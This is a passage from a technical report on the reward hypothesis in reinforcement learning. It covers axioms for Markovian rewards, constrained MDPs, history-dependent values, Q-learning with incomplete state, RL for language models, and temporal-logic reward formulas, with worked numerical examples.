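Since $u(\varepsilon)=0$, this is the formula in the theorem. Conversely, if the formula holds, then $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ for every lottery $A$, so it is the same for $A$ and $B$, and rearranging gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

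Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

$$u(t_1,t_2,t_3)=r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

This is a discounted return, except that each transition has its own discount. A constant $\gamma(t)$ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return. If $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, the return is a plain sum, which also covers average reward, because a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher total. Episodic tasks have $\gamma(t)=0$ at the end of each episode. The preferences determine the discount, so the engineer can't choose among these forms for convenience.

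Bowling and colleagues show how to recover the reward and discount functions by asking the designer to make comparisons. Their algorithm first sorts the single transitions and the histories in which one transition happens twice. The number of comparisons this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. The algorithm then finds each one's utility by searching for gambles that leave the designer indifferent. The discount is $\gamma(t)=u(t\cdot t)/u(t)-1$, so if a transition has utility 4 when it happens once and 7 when it happens twice in a row, its discount is 0.75. This formula divides by zero if the transition's utility is 0, but the discount can then be calculated from any other history $h$ with non-zero utility, using $\gamma(t)=(u(t\cdot h)-u(t))/u(h)$.

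### What "Markov" means in the theorem

The reward in the theorem depends on the latest observation and action. That observation need not be an MDP state, since the next observation may depend on the whole history. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal. An agent may need to remember earlier observations and actions to predict what will happen next, even if it can compute its reward without them.

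The theorem also applies when the designer sees more than the agent. The preferences are then over histories of the designer's observations, and the reward is Markovian in those observations. The same reward may still depend on history in terms of the agent's observations, as in the coffee problem when the agent sees only its location.

The variable discount creates a further complication for a standard learning agent, which receives one number at each step and uses a fixed discount. Suppose a quiz contestant may take 10 points at the start on condition that all later points count half. Accepting has $r=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and declining has $r=0$ and $\gamma=1$. These preferences satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues propose sending a standard agent rewards that already include the discount. But a later answer worth 100 points then earns 50 or 100 depending on whether the contestant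 took the deal, so the reward is non-Markovian in the sense of the first section. The designer can avoid this by sending $\gamma(t)$ as a separate signal or by adding the product of past discounts to the state.

### Why the milk task fails

The theorem gives a second explanation of why no Markovian reward expresses the previous section's milk task, in which a shopper should buy milk in exactly one of two shops. Let $t_b$ and $t_s$ stand for buying and skipping in the first shop, and $B$ and $S$ for buying and skipping in the second. The designer wants

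$$t_b\cdot S\succ t_b\cdot B\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_s\cdot B\succ t_s\cdot S$$

Under the fifth axiom, a discount can shrink or erase the difference in utility between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. The first preference requires $\gamma(t_b)\,(u(S)-u(B))$ to be positive, so skipping in the second shop must have the higher utility on its own. The second preference requires $\gamma(t_s)\,(u(B)-u(S))$ to be positive, so buying must have the higher utility, which contradicts the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions only the comparison after buying, which is consistent with the axiom unless it is combined with the other comparison.

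A negative multiplier would make it possible to express the task for a single round. Suppose each purchase earns 1, each skip earns 0, and buying in the first shop multiplies all later rewards by −1. Then buying once totals 1 in either shop, while buying twice or never buying totals 0. But in the second shop the agent would have to remember the sign, which amounts to remembering whether it already has milk.

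### How the axioms developed

Economists derived similar formulas for streams of consumption long before these papers. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the approach to reinforcement learning and questioned whether one fixed discount could represent all rational preferences. His main example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with paths at three levels, and can jump down a level but can't climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven routes and shows that no three-state MDP with a fixed discount reproduces them. With $\gamma=0.9$, if the rewards fit five of the routes, the remaining two get values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order.

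Pitis adds three axioms to the classical four. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences among future plans to be the same just before and just after it takes an action. Another requires indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour, and the third makes events in the very distant future matter less and less. Together they imply that the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy $\Pi$ has the form

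$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

The factor $\Gamma(s,a)$ must be positive, but it can exceed 1 as long as the future is still discounted in the long run. The economists Meyer and Epstein had ruled out factors above 1 because utilities would grow without limit if a step with such a factor could be repeated any number of times before some valuable future. Pitis replies that not every sequence can happen. For example, it makes no sense to ask how a chess player values the moves e4, e4, e4 and so on. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* keeps the limit of 1, but assumes it in the fifth axiom rather than deriving it.

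A reward with a fixed discount can still preserve the optimal policy. Let $U^*$ be the utility under the optimal policy. For any $\gamma$ below 1, Pitis shows that the reward $R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$ gives an MDP with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. This reward may rank the other policies incorrectly, which matters for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

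Pitis's preferences concern "prospects", each a state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. He rejects starting from preferences over completed histories. If two drivers both get home safely but one overtook on a blind bend, it is unclear whether the designer should compare what happened or what could have happened. Pitis repeats this objection in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), and doubts that preferences over trajectories satisfy independence without further assumptions. A designer can partly meet the objection by recording the overtaking itself as a bad event, since the history includes actions. Pitis also acknowledges that, in practice, nobody can observe most of the preferences his theory assumes, because an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state.

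Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh returned to trajectories in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* and needed only one additional axiom. Their memorylessness axiom requires that a shared past never change the ranking of two futures:

$$\tau\cdot L\succsim\tau\cdot M\iff L\succsim M$$

Here $\tau$ is any trajectory, and $L$ and $M$ are lotteries that start where it ends. The agent then ranks these lotteries the same way before and after $\tau$, so by the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the utilities before and after differ only in zero point and unit. For a single transition $t$, the shift in the zero point is the reward $r(t)$ and the change of unit is a positive multiplier $m(t)$, so $u(t\cdot\tau)=r(t)+m(t)u(\tau)$.

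Memorylessness still allows the quiz contestant's deal, where combining the better option at each step can give a worse total. Ten points are better than none, and an answer worth 100 points is better than one worth 80 whether or not the contestant took the deal. Yet taking the deal and then winning 100 gives 60 points, while declining it and then winning 80 gives 80. To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh introduce a stronger axiom, additivity. If two gambles share a past in one branch, replacing that past in both doesn't change the preference between them, even when their other branches differ. This forces every $m(t)$ to be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Ordinary discounting can still enter through the environment, as a fixed chance at every step that the episode ends.

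Under their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, the utility of a trajectory depends only on its start and end states. This suits chess, where any route to checkmate is equally good, but not figure skating. The utility of a trajectory from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ for some function $\phi$ of the state. This is the undiscounted form of the potential terms in the first section.

| Axiom added to the classical four | Utility of $t$ followed by $h$ | Condition on the multiplier |
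|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $r(t)+m(t)u(h)$ | Positive |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$ | Between 0 and 1 |
| Additivity | $r(t)+u(h)$ | Always 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | Change in $\phi$ from start to end | Always 1 |

The axiom of Bowling and colleagues is equivalent to memorylessness only if $\gamma(t)$ is required to be strictly positive. They state the equivalence for $\gamma(t) \ge 0$, but their proof assumes $\gamma(t) > 0$. A transition with $\gamma(t)=0$ makes all later futures equally good, whereas memorylessness requires every strict preference to be preserved. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by redefining memorylessness so that each event must either preserve all preferences about what follows or make the agent indifferent to what follows, in which case the event is terminal.

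### Constraints on averages

The best-known challenge to the reward hypothesis on these terms comes from constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above set minimums. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to slow a virus while maintaining economic output.

His formal example has two states, left and right, and counts only the first reward. From the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constraint reward. An agent that starts in the right state must stay there and earns 1 on both. The expected constraint reward must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. If it always moves, its expected constraint reward is −0.5, which violates the constraint. The best permitted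 policy moves with probability one third and earns an expected main reward of 0.5. The best permitted deterministic policy never moves and earns 0.25. If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.5, always moving satisfies the constraint.

So the right behaviour in the left state is randomised and depends on how likely the agent was to start elsewhere. If a designer merges the two rewards by adding $\lambda$ times the constraint reward to the main one, moving earns $1-\lambda$ and staying earns 0. The agent then always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including those that break the constraint.

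*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces the problem to the axioms with an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice. The histories LL, LR, RL and RR have main totals of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and constraint totals of −1, −1, −1 and 1. The expected constraint total must be at least 0, and any lottery that meets this constraint is better than any that doesn't.

| Lottery | Expected main total | Expected constraint total | Permitted? |
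|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: RL or RR with equal chance | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| $B$: LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half $A$, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half $B$, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

$A$ is better than $B$ because $B$ breaks the constraint. If we mix each evenly with RR, both resulting lotteries satisfy the constraint, and the one that contains $B$ is better because it has the higher main total. This reversal violates independence.

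The paper's example for continuity doesn't work, because it treats RR as breaking the constraint although RR's constraint total is +1. The same payoffs do give a valid example. $A$ is better than RR, which is better than LL, so continuity requires some mixture of $A$ and LL to be exactly as good as RR. A mixture with probability $p$ of $A$ has a constraint total of $-(1-p)$, so for every $p$ below 1 it breaks the constraint and is worse than RR. At $p=1$ it is $A$, which is better than RR.

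This could count against the reward hypothesis or against constrained goals. Bowling and colleagues lean towards rejecting constrained goals. They argue that even someone who rejects independence should find it hard to reject the weaker principle of sequential consistency, that what is best after a given history should not depend on histories that might have happened but didn't. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either RR or a choice between $A$ and $B$. Before the toss, the agent should plan to choose $B$, because the chance of RR offsets $B$'s violation of the constraint. If the toss then gives the choice, RR is no longer possible and only $A$ meets the constraint. This makes a constraint on averages look odd for a decision made once. It is more reasonable for a policy that runs thousands of times, such as one controlling a fleet of vehicles, because the good outcomes that offset the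 bad ones actually occur.

Giving up continuity alone has milder consequences. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that utilities then become lists of numbers compared entry by entry, so that the second entry matters only when the first is tied. This suits a designer who regards some accident as so bad that no benefit justifies even a tiny increase in its probability. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events and prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite MDP with such rewards still has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs lack this guarantee because they also violate independence.

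### Do goals have to satisfy the axioms?

The theorem settles which preferences have a Markovian reward, but not whether all goals are preferences of that kind. The completeness axiom is open to doubt because some values may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect. A stick can be longer than a billiard ball, for example, but it can't simply be greater. Happiness and justice may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two things differs from finding them equally good, because a small improvement to one would break a tie but might not make happiness and justice comparable. A reward function can match every comparison a designer makes, but it also ranks the pairs the designer left unranked. Bowling and colleagues recognise the distinction between incomparable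 and equally good options and note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, but their own theorem keeps the axiom.

Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. In each choice, both options include an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites this pattern as a reason to think the axioms exclude risk-sensitive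 goals.

Psychologists, notably Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found other ways in which people depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have consistent goals and still pursue them badly, and that the theorem concerns only goals that someone can express rationally. Pitis similarly attributes such departures to people's limited capacity to reason. Separating goals from behaviour protects the theorem but is less help to a designer who has to infer a goal from people's choices. If those choices violate independence, the designer must decide which ones to treat as mistakes, and the theorem does not determine which ones are.

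Abel co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and later wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* with Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan. In the later paper, they want designers to know that writing down a Markovian reward commits them to all five axioms, and to consider other ways of describing goals when that commitment is too strong. They don't ask researchers to abandon reward, and they add that preferences are also only one way to describe goals.

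## How are values and optimal policies defined when reward depends on history or on time?

Preferences that satisfy only the four classical axioms may need a reward that depends on the whole history. The return is still a discounted sum, but a state may no longer have a single value. In the delivery problem, suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and the task ends with the first rewarded delivery. An agent at the junction with coffee can receive a reward of 1 on its next step. An agent there without coffee needs three steps, so the discounted value of the same reward is $0.9^2=0.81$. The value of being at the junction depends on what happened before, so value must be defined as a function of the history.

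### Values over histories

Let $h$ be a history that ends in state $s$, and write $has'$ for the same history extended by an action $a$ and a next state $s'$. The value of a policy after $h$ is the expected return from that point on:

$$V^{\pi}(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(h,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(has')\Big)$$

The best achievable value satisfies

$$V^{*}(h)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(h,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(has')\Big)$$

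These are the Bellman equations from the first section with histories in place of states, but the transitions still depend only on $s$ and $a$. Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, use a more general version in which the next observation may also depend on the whole history.

If the history $h$ is the state, the reward is Markovian, and the problem is a standard MDP because the current history and action also determine the probabilities of the next history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives general conditions under which an MDP with expanded states is equivalent to a problem with history-dependent rewards. Each expanded state must correspond to one original state and offer the same actions with the same transition probabilities. The starting states must correspond, and the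 rewards must agree along matching sequences. Every policy for the expanded MDP then translates into a policy of equal value for the original problem. A policy that is stationary in the expanded MDP can be history-dependent in the original.

In one example with two states, the agent receives a reward only the first time it reaches the second state. From the first state, action $a$ reaches the second with probability 0.1 and action $b$ with probability 0.5. Before the agent receives the reward, if the reward is 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the first state has value 0.82 under $b$ and 0.47 under $a$. Afterwards its value is 0 under either action, so the choice doesn't matter. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has ever reached the second state is enough to make this reward Markovian.

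If the state is the whole history, there are infinitely many states, so the theorem about finite MDPs does not apply directly. An optimal policy still exists if there are finitely many actions, the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Suppose we guess a bounded value for every history and put the guesses into the right-hand side of the optimality equation. If two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$, the results differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the equation multiplies future values by $\gamma$. Repeating the calculation shrinks the difference towards zero, so exactly one bounded function solves the equation. An agent that chooses a maximising action after every history achieves these values, because any error in the values $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$. The optimal policy can therefore be deterministic.

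Without these conditions, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can end a game after any number of steps $n$ and collect a prize of $n/(n+1)$. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the prize, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, stopping after three steps is best and has a value of about 0.55. If the prize is instead $2^n$, which has no upper bound, waiting one more step is always better even with this discount.

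Despite this existence result, the problem can still be hard to solve, because there can be $(|S||A|)^t$ histories of $t$ steps from a known start. The delivery agent has a choice only at the junction, but if it carries on after each delivery, twenty visits there allow $2^{20}$ routes, more than a million. Practical methods therefore look for a compact memory to replace the full history.

### What memory is worth in the delivery problem

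Return to the version that ends with the first paid delivery. Let $N$ be the junction without coffee and $C$ the junction with coffee. A trip to either side and back takes two steps, which multiplies later rewards by 0.81. For an agent that remembers whether it has coffee, the optimal values are

$$V^{*}(C)=\max\big(1,\;0.81\,V^{*}(C)\big)=1$$

$$V^{*}(N)=\max\big(0.81\,V^{*}(C),\;0.81\,V^{*}(N)\big)=0.81$$

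With coffee the agent should go right and collect 1. Without coffee it should go left.

An agent that sees only its location has to follow the same rule on every visit to the junction. If it always goes left, it never reaches the office, and if it always goes right, it never has coffee. Both deterministic policies earn 0. Now suppose the agent goes left with probability $p$ on every visit. Then

$$V(C)=(1-p)+0.81\,p\,V(C)$$

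$$V(N)=0.81\,\big(p\,V(C)+(1-p)\,V(N)\big)$$

and solving the two equations gives

$$V(N)=\frac{0.81\,p(1-p)}{0.19+0.6561\,p(1-p)}$$

This value rises with $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. The best random policy therefore goes left half the time and earns $0.2025/0.3540$, or about 0.57. If the task continues after each delivery, an agent with memory earns 2.36 in total and the best random policy earns 1.07.

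Here, randomising beats the best deterministic policy because a deterministic agent would repeat the same mistake forever. Randomising never has this advantage in an ordinary MDP. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes reports of the same advantage in several other non-Markovian problems.

### Rewards on a known schedule

When the reward follows a known schedule, the agent needs to know only the time as well as the state. For a task of $H$ steps, let $V^{*}_t(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ at step $t$, and let $V^{*}_{H+1}(s)=0$ for every state, since nothing is left to earn. Then

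$$V^{*}_t(s)=\max_a\Big(R_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}_{t+1}(s')\Big)$$

Backward induction solves this equation for the last step, then works back to the first. The number of values to calculate grows linearly with the length of the task, not exponentially.

Suppose a taxi driver has three hours left in a shift. Each hour, the driver can work at the current place or spend it driving to the other one and earn nothing. There is no discounting.

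| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares at the station | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fares at the airport | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Value of being at the airport | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of being at the station | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Best action at the station | Work | Drive | Work |

In the last hour, the station is worth 2 and the airport 5. In hour 2, a driver at the station can earn a total of 4 from then on by working or 5 by driving to the airport, so driving is better. In hour 1, working earns 2 and leaves the driver at the station, where the remaining two hours are worth 5. The optimal policy earns 7, while no policy that ignores the hour can earn more than 6.

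As in the first section, adding the time to the state turns this into an ordinary MDP. If the schedule repeats every $L$ steps, the clock needs to show only the phase $\ell$ of the cycle, which runs from 0 to $L-1$ and then returns to 0:

$$V^{*}_{\ell}(s)=\max_a\Big(R_{\ell}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}_{\ell+1}(s')\Big)$$

Here $\ell+1$ means 0 when $\ell=L-1$. This gives $L$ times as many states as before, even if the task never ends. A schedule that never repeats requires a clock that counts forever, but discounting lets the agent plan over a finite period with little loss. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward after the first 100 steps is less than 0.0003. These methods don't handle changes that follow no known schedule.

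An agent can also use the time step instead of memory when the reward rule never changes. For example, a delivery agent that starts at the junction without coffee can earn 0.81 by going left at step 0 and right at step 2, without keeping track of whether it has coffee.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) give another example in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*. An agent at the start of a long corridor of $2n$ identical-looking cells sees whether the goal is up or down at the far end. If it remembers only a fixed number of recent observations and actions, it needs a memory longer than the corridor, but a clock with a three-step cycle is enough for a corridor of any length. The agent sets off at once if the goal is up, waits one step if it is down, and then pauses at every third step. The phase of the clock when it reaches the end therefore depends on where the goal is, and the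 agent uses that phase to choose which way to turn.

### What Q-learning does when the state leaves something out

After taking action $a$ in state $z$, an agent that uses Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(z,a)$ of the return a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $z'$:

$$Q(z,a)\leftarrow Q(z,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z',a')-Q(z,a)\Big)$$

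In an ordinary finite MDP, the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. According to Sinha and colleagues, for this kind of calculation to give an optimal policy, the state must predict both the next state and the expected reward as well as the full history does. In the delivery problem, location predicts the next location but not the reward.

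Q-learning's estimates usually still converge when the state is insufficient. Kara and Yüksel (2023) prove this in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* for cases where long-run averages converge and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The estimates converge to the solution of a hypothetical MDP whose rewards and transitions are averages over everything the state leaves out. These averages depend on how the agent behaved while learning.

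The result can be bad even in a small problem. Suppose the delivery task continues after each delivery and the agent, while learning, goes left on half of its visits to the junction. It has coffee at the junction exactly when its previous turn was left, so going right earns 0.5 on average and going left earns 0. Either way, the agent is back at the junction two steps later. Writing $V$ for the larger of the two estimates at the junction, the limits satisfy

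$$Q(\text{right})=0.5+0.81\,V,\qquad Q(\text{left})=0.81\,V$$

Solving gives estimated values of 2.63 for going right and 2.13 for going left. The agent therefore learns to always go right, which earns nothing. The estimate of 2.63 is also higher than the 2.36 that an agent with perfect memory can earn. If the agent had gone left 90 per cent of the time during learning, the estimate would have been 4.74, and the learned policy would have been the same.

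A clock makes a good policy available, but Q-learning still doesn't learn it. At every phase, both turns lead back to the same location at the same time, so Q-learning gives the left turn no credit for the coffee and assigns the right turn a higher value.

Sinha and colleagues found mixed results when they added a clock in a problem with six hidden states and only two observations. The best deterministic policy earned 2.63 without a clock and 6.79 with a two-step cycle. Q-learning with the two-step cycle found a policy worth 6.79, 1.06 or 0.53, depending on which of three behaviour policies it followed during training. The paper's theory assumes that the behaviour policy stays fixed, so it doesn't cover the common practice of mostly taking the action that currently looks best.

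Majeed and Hutter identify when Q-learning finds the correct values even though the state omits some information about the history. Let $Q^{*}(h,a)$ be the best expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$. Whenever two histories lead to the same state, they must have the same $Q^{*}(h,a)$ for every action. Q-learning converges to the optimal values if this condition holds, rewards are bounded and the agent keeps returning to every state. Each history may imply a different update on average, but all the updates move the estimates towards the same values. The condition is also necessary, because a table with one entry per state and action can't store two different values. Q-learning may converge without it, as Kara and Yüksel show, but not to the true optimal values.

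The condition allows rewards to differ between histories if later rewards make up the difference. One of Majeed and Hutter's examples has four hidden situations and a state that reveals only one of two digits. With $\gamma=0.9$, two situations that look the same give immediate rewards of 0.24 and 0, but the second leads to a better next state, and both have a total value of 4.74. Q-learning converged to the correct values in their simulations. They chose the rewards so that the differences cancel exactly, which a designer can't expect to happen by chance. In the delivery task that ends with the first rewarded delivery, going right from the junction has a value of 1 with coffee and 0.66 without, so the condition fails.

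### History-dependent rewards and hidden states

A non-Markovian reward is different from a partially observed environment, though the two are easily confused. In the delivery problem, the agent sees the entire state as the designer defined it, but the reward depends on the past. An agent that knows the reward rule and remembers its route can always work out the next reward, whereas in a partially observed environment the reward may depend on a fact the agent has never seen.

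Suppose the coffee machine fails half the time, the agent can't tell when it has failed, and only a full cup earns the reward of 1 at the office. After one visit to the machine, the agent can't know whether it will get the reward, even if it remembers every step it took. From its full history, it can compute only an expected reward of 0.5.

The original delivery problem can be written as a partially observable MDP with the coffee as a hidden part of the state, although an agent with full memory always knows that part. When uncertainty remains even with full memory, the history of observations and actions still works as a state if expected rewards replace actual ones. Given this history, the probability that the cup is full doesn't depend on the policy that produced the actions, whereas the average reward that misled Q-learning did, because location alone left out the agent's past turns.

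### Text so far as the state

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the state already is the history. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the usual formulation in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt $x$ and the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_t$ written so far. An action is the next token, and the transition adds it to the text. The reward is typically 0 until the answer is complete and then a single score, such as 1 for a correct answer. The discount is usually 1, which causes no difficulty because every answer has a maximum length.

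A score for the finished answer is Markovian in this state, however much it depends on the order or consistency of what the model wrote. A penalty for contradicting the opening sentence, for example, needs no extra memory because the opening sentence is still in the state. The length of the text also serves as a clock. For a model with token probabilities $P_\theta$, the value of an unfinished answer is

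$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\sum_{y}P_\theta(y\mid x,y_{1:t})\,V(x,y_{1:t},y)$$

and the value of a finished answer is its score. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the model will go on to finish correctly.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this formulation is barely sequential. Because the state changes only as text is added, the model in effect chooses one complete answer and receives one reward, which makes the task a contextual bandit (a problem with a single choice in each situation). They add that a popular training method, GRPO, gives every token in an answer equal credit. In their experiments on mathematical problems, repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct and incorrect answers did about as well as GRPO. But equal credit comes from the training method, not from using the text as the state. Unfinished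 answers still differ in value, and Yang and colleagues describe reward models that score each step of a solution.

Using the text as the state can slow learning, as using any full history can. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained small neural networks to open a lock by choosing ten correct actions in a row, with any mistake sending them back to the start. A network given its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one given the list of its past actions had not succeeded after 800,000.

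They also trained a language model with four billion parameters on logic puzzles. It solved 2.5 per cent of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes into place, when the state was its past actions, and 76.1 per cent when the state was the puzzle's current position. On Sudoku, the figures were 92.3 and 97.1 per cent. An open-ended writing task may lack the known compact state that these puzzles have.

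The score is not a function of the text when it depends on something outside the conversation. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents on problems such as a phone with no mobile data. The agent can look up the customer's account, but only the simulated user can operate the phone. The test checks only the final state of the phone and the account. A user may report that airplane mode is off when it is still on, so two identical conversations can receive different scores. The transcript then determines only the expected reward, as with the unreliable coffee machine. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the same situation on a larger scale, with an office agent whose environment includes millions of files that it can't read into its context.

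The agent may also lose access to part of its own history. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agent sees only a limited window of past interaction, but the reward depends on the whole trajectory. Even a reward based entirely on the text is then non-Markovian in what the agent sees.

A user's unstated intentions are hidden too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned standard test questions into conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals details, revises them and switches tasks. Midway through, the transcript doesn't determine what the user will finally want. By the last message, the user has stated the whole task, so the transcript does determine the right answer. Yet GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99 per cent to 80.5 per cent after six such changes. A trained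 model may therefore fail to use the information in the state, even when that information is enough for an optimal policy.

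## How much of the history must the state remember?

If the state includes the full text of a conversation, any reward based on that text is Markovian, but the text usually contains far more than the reward depends on. In the delivery problem, an agent may have walked back and forth a thousand times, but the only part of that history that affects its future rewards is whether it has fetched coffee since its last visit to the office.

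The state has to distinguish two histories that end in the same place only if some possible continuation would earn different rewards after one than after the other. Grouping histories by this test gives the smallest memory that makes the reward Markovian. In the delivery problem, a person can work out the groups quickly. Researchers in automated planning wanted an algorithm to find them, which requires the designer to write the reward rule in a form that a computer can analyse.

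### Rewards as formulas about the past

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, define a decision process with non-Markovian rewards. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. Because there are infinitely many possible sequences, the designer can't list a reward for each one, and instead writes a finite set of logical formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers attached to the formulas that are true.

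The formulas belong to past linear temporal logic, which adds two basic operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- $\ominus f$ ("previously $f$") is true if $f$ was true one step ago.
- $f\,\mathsf{S}\,g$ ("$f$ since $g$") is true if $g$ was true at some point, now or earlier, and $f$ has been true at every step after that.

Other useful operators, such as "at some time so far", can be defined from these. Every operator refers only to the present or past, so no reward can depend on future events.

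The logic can express many ordinary instructions. A designer can reward a goal $G$ only the first time it holds, or at most once every $k$ steps. Rewards can also fall with delay. If the designer attaches rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ to responding within one, two and three steps of a request, a robot that responds in one step earns all three, and one that takes three steps earns only $r_3$.

Let $M$ mean that the delivery agent is at the coffee machine and $O$ that it is at the office. The reward of 1 then belongs to the formula

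$$\varphi = O\wedge\ominus c,\qquad\text{where } c=\neg O\,\mathsf{S}\,M$$

The formula $c$ is true if the agent is carrying coffee, meaning that it has been to the machine and has not been at the office since. The agent earns its reward when it is at the office and was carrying coffee one step ago.

### Translating the delivery rule

To turn such a formula into extra state, Bacchus and colleagues work out what must have been true one step ago for the formula to be true now. They call this operation regression. It relies on the equivalence

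$$f\,\mathsf{S}\,g\;\equiv\;g\vee\big(f\wedge\ominus(f\,\mathsf{S}\,g)\big)$$

"$f$ since $g$" holds now if $g$ holds now, or if $f$ holds now and "$f$ since $g$" already held one step ago. For the delivery rule this gives $c\equiv M\vee(\neg O\wedge\ominus c)$. Filling in the agent's current location settles everything except, in some cases, the earlier value of $c$:

| Current location | $c$ is true now | $\varphi$ is true now |
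|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | Always | Never |
| Junction | If $c$ was true one step ago | Never |
| Office | Never | If $c$ was true one step ago |

The algorithm then builds the expanded states forwards from the start. The agent begins at the junction with $c$ false. Turning left takes it to the machine, where $c$ is true, and from there it returns to the junction with $c$ still true. If it then turns right, it reaches the office with $\varphi$ true, which earns a reward of 1. The next step returns it to the starting state, the junction with $c$ false. Turning right from that state leads to the office with $\varphi$ false. Every other move leads to a state already on the list, so the algorithm stops with five states.

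Four states were enough in the first section of this report because the reward was attached to the step into the office. Bacchus and colleagues attach rewards to states, so they need separate states for a rewarded arrival and an unrewarded one, even though everything after them is the same.

A cruder version of the algorithm labels each state with whether each part of the reward formula is true. In the delivery problem it produces six states, because it splits the coffee-machine state in two according to whether the agent was already carrying coffee when it arrived, which doesn't affect any reward. A variant of the standard method for minimizing finite automata can then merge the two states in time polynomial in the size of the expansion. Alternatively, the designer can regress the reward formula repeatedly through the environment, keeping only the formulas this produces. This gives the five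 states directly, but for some formulas the number of rounds grows exponentially.

If the reward formulas have total length $L$, each original state needs at most $2^L$ labels. Some short rules do need exponentially many labels. For example, an agent that earns a reward whenever $P$ was true exactly $n$ steps ago has to know at which of the last $n$ steps $P$ was true, and there are $2^n$ possibilities.

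### What "smallest" means

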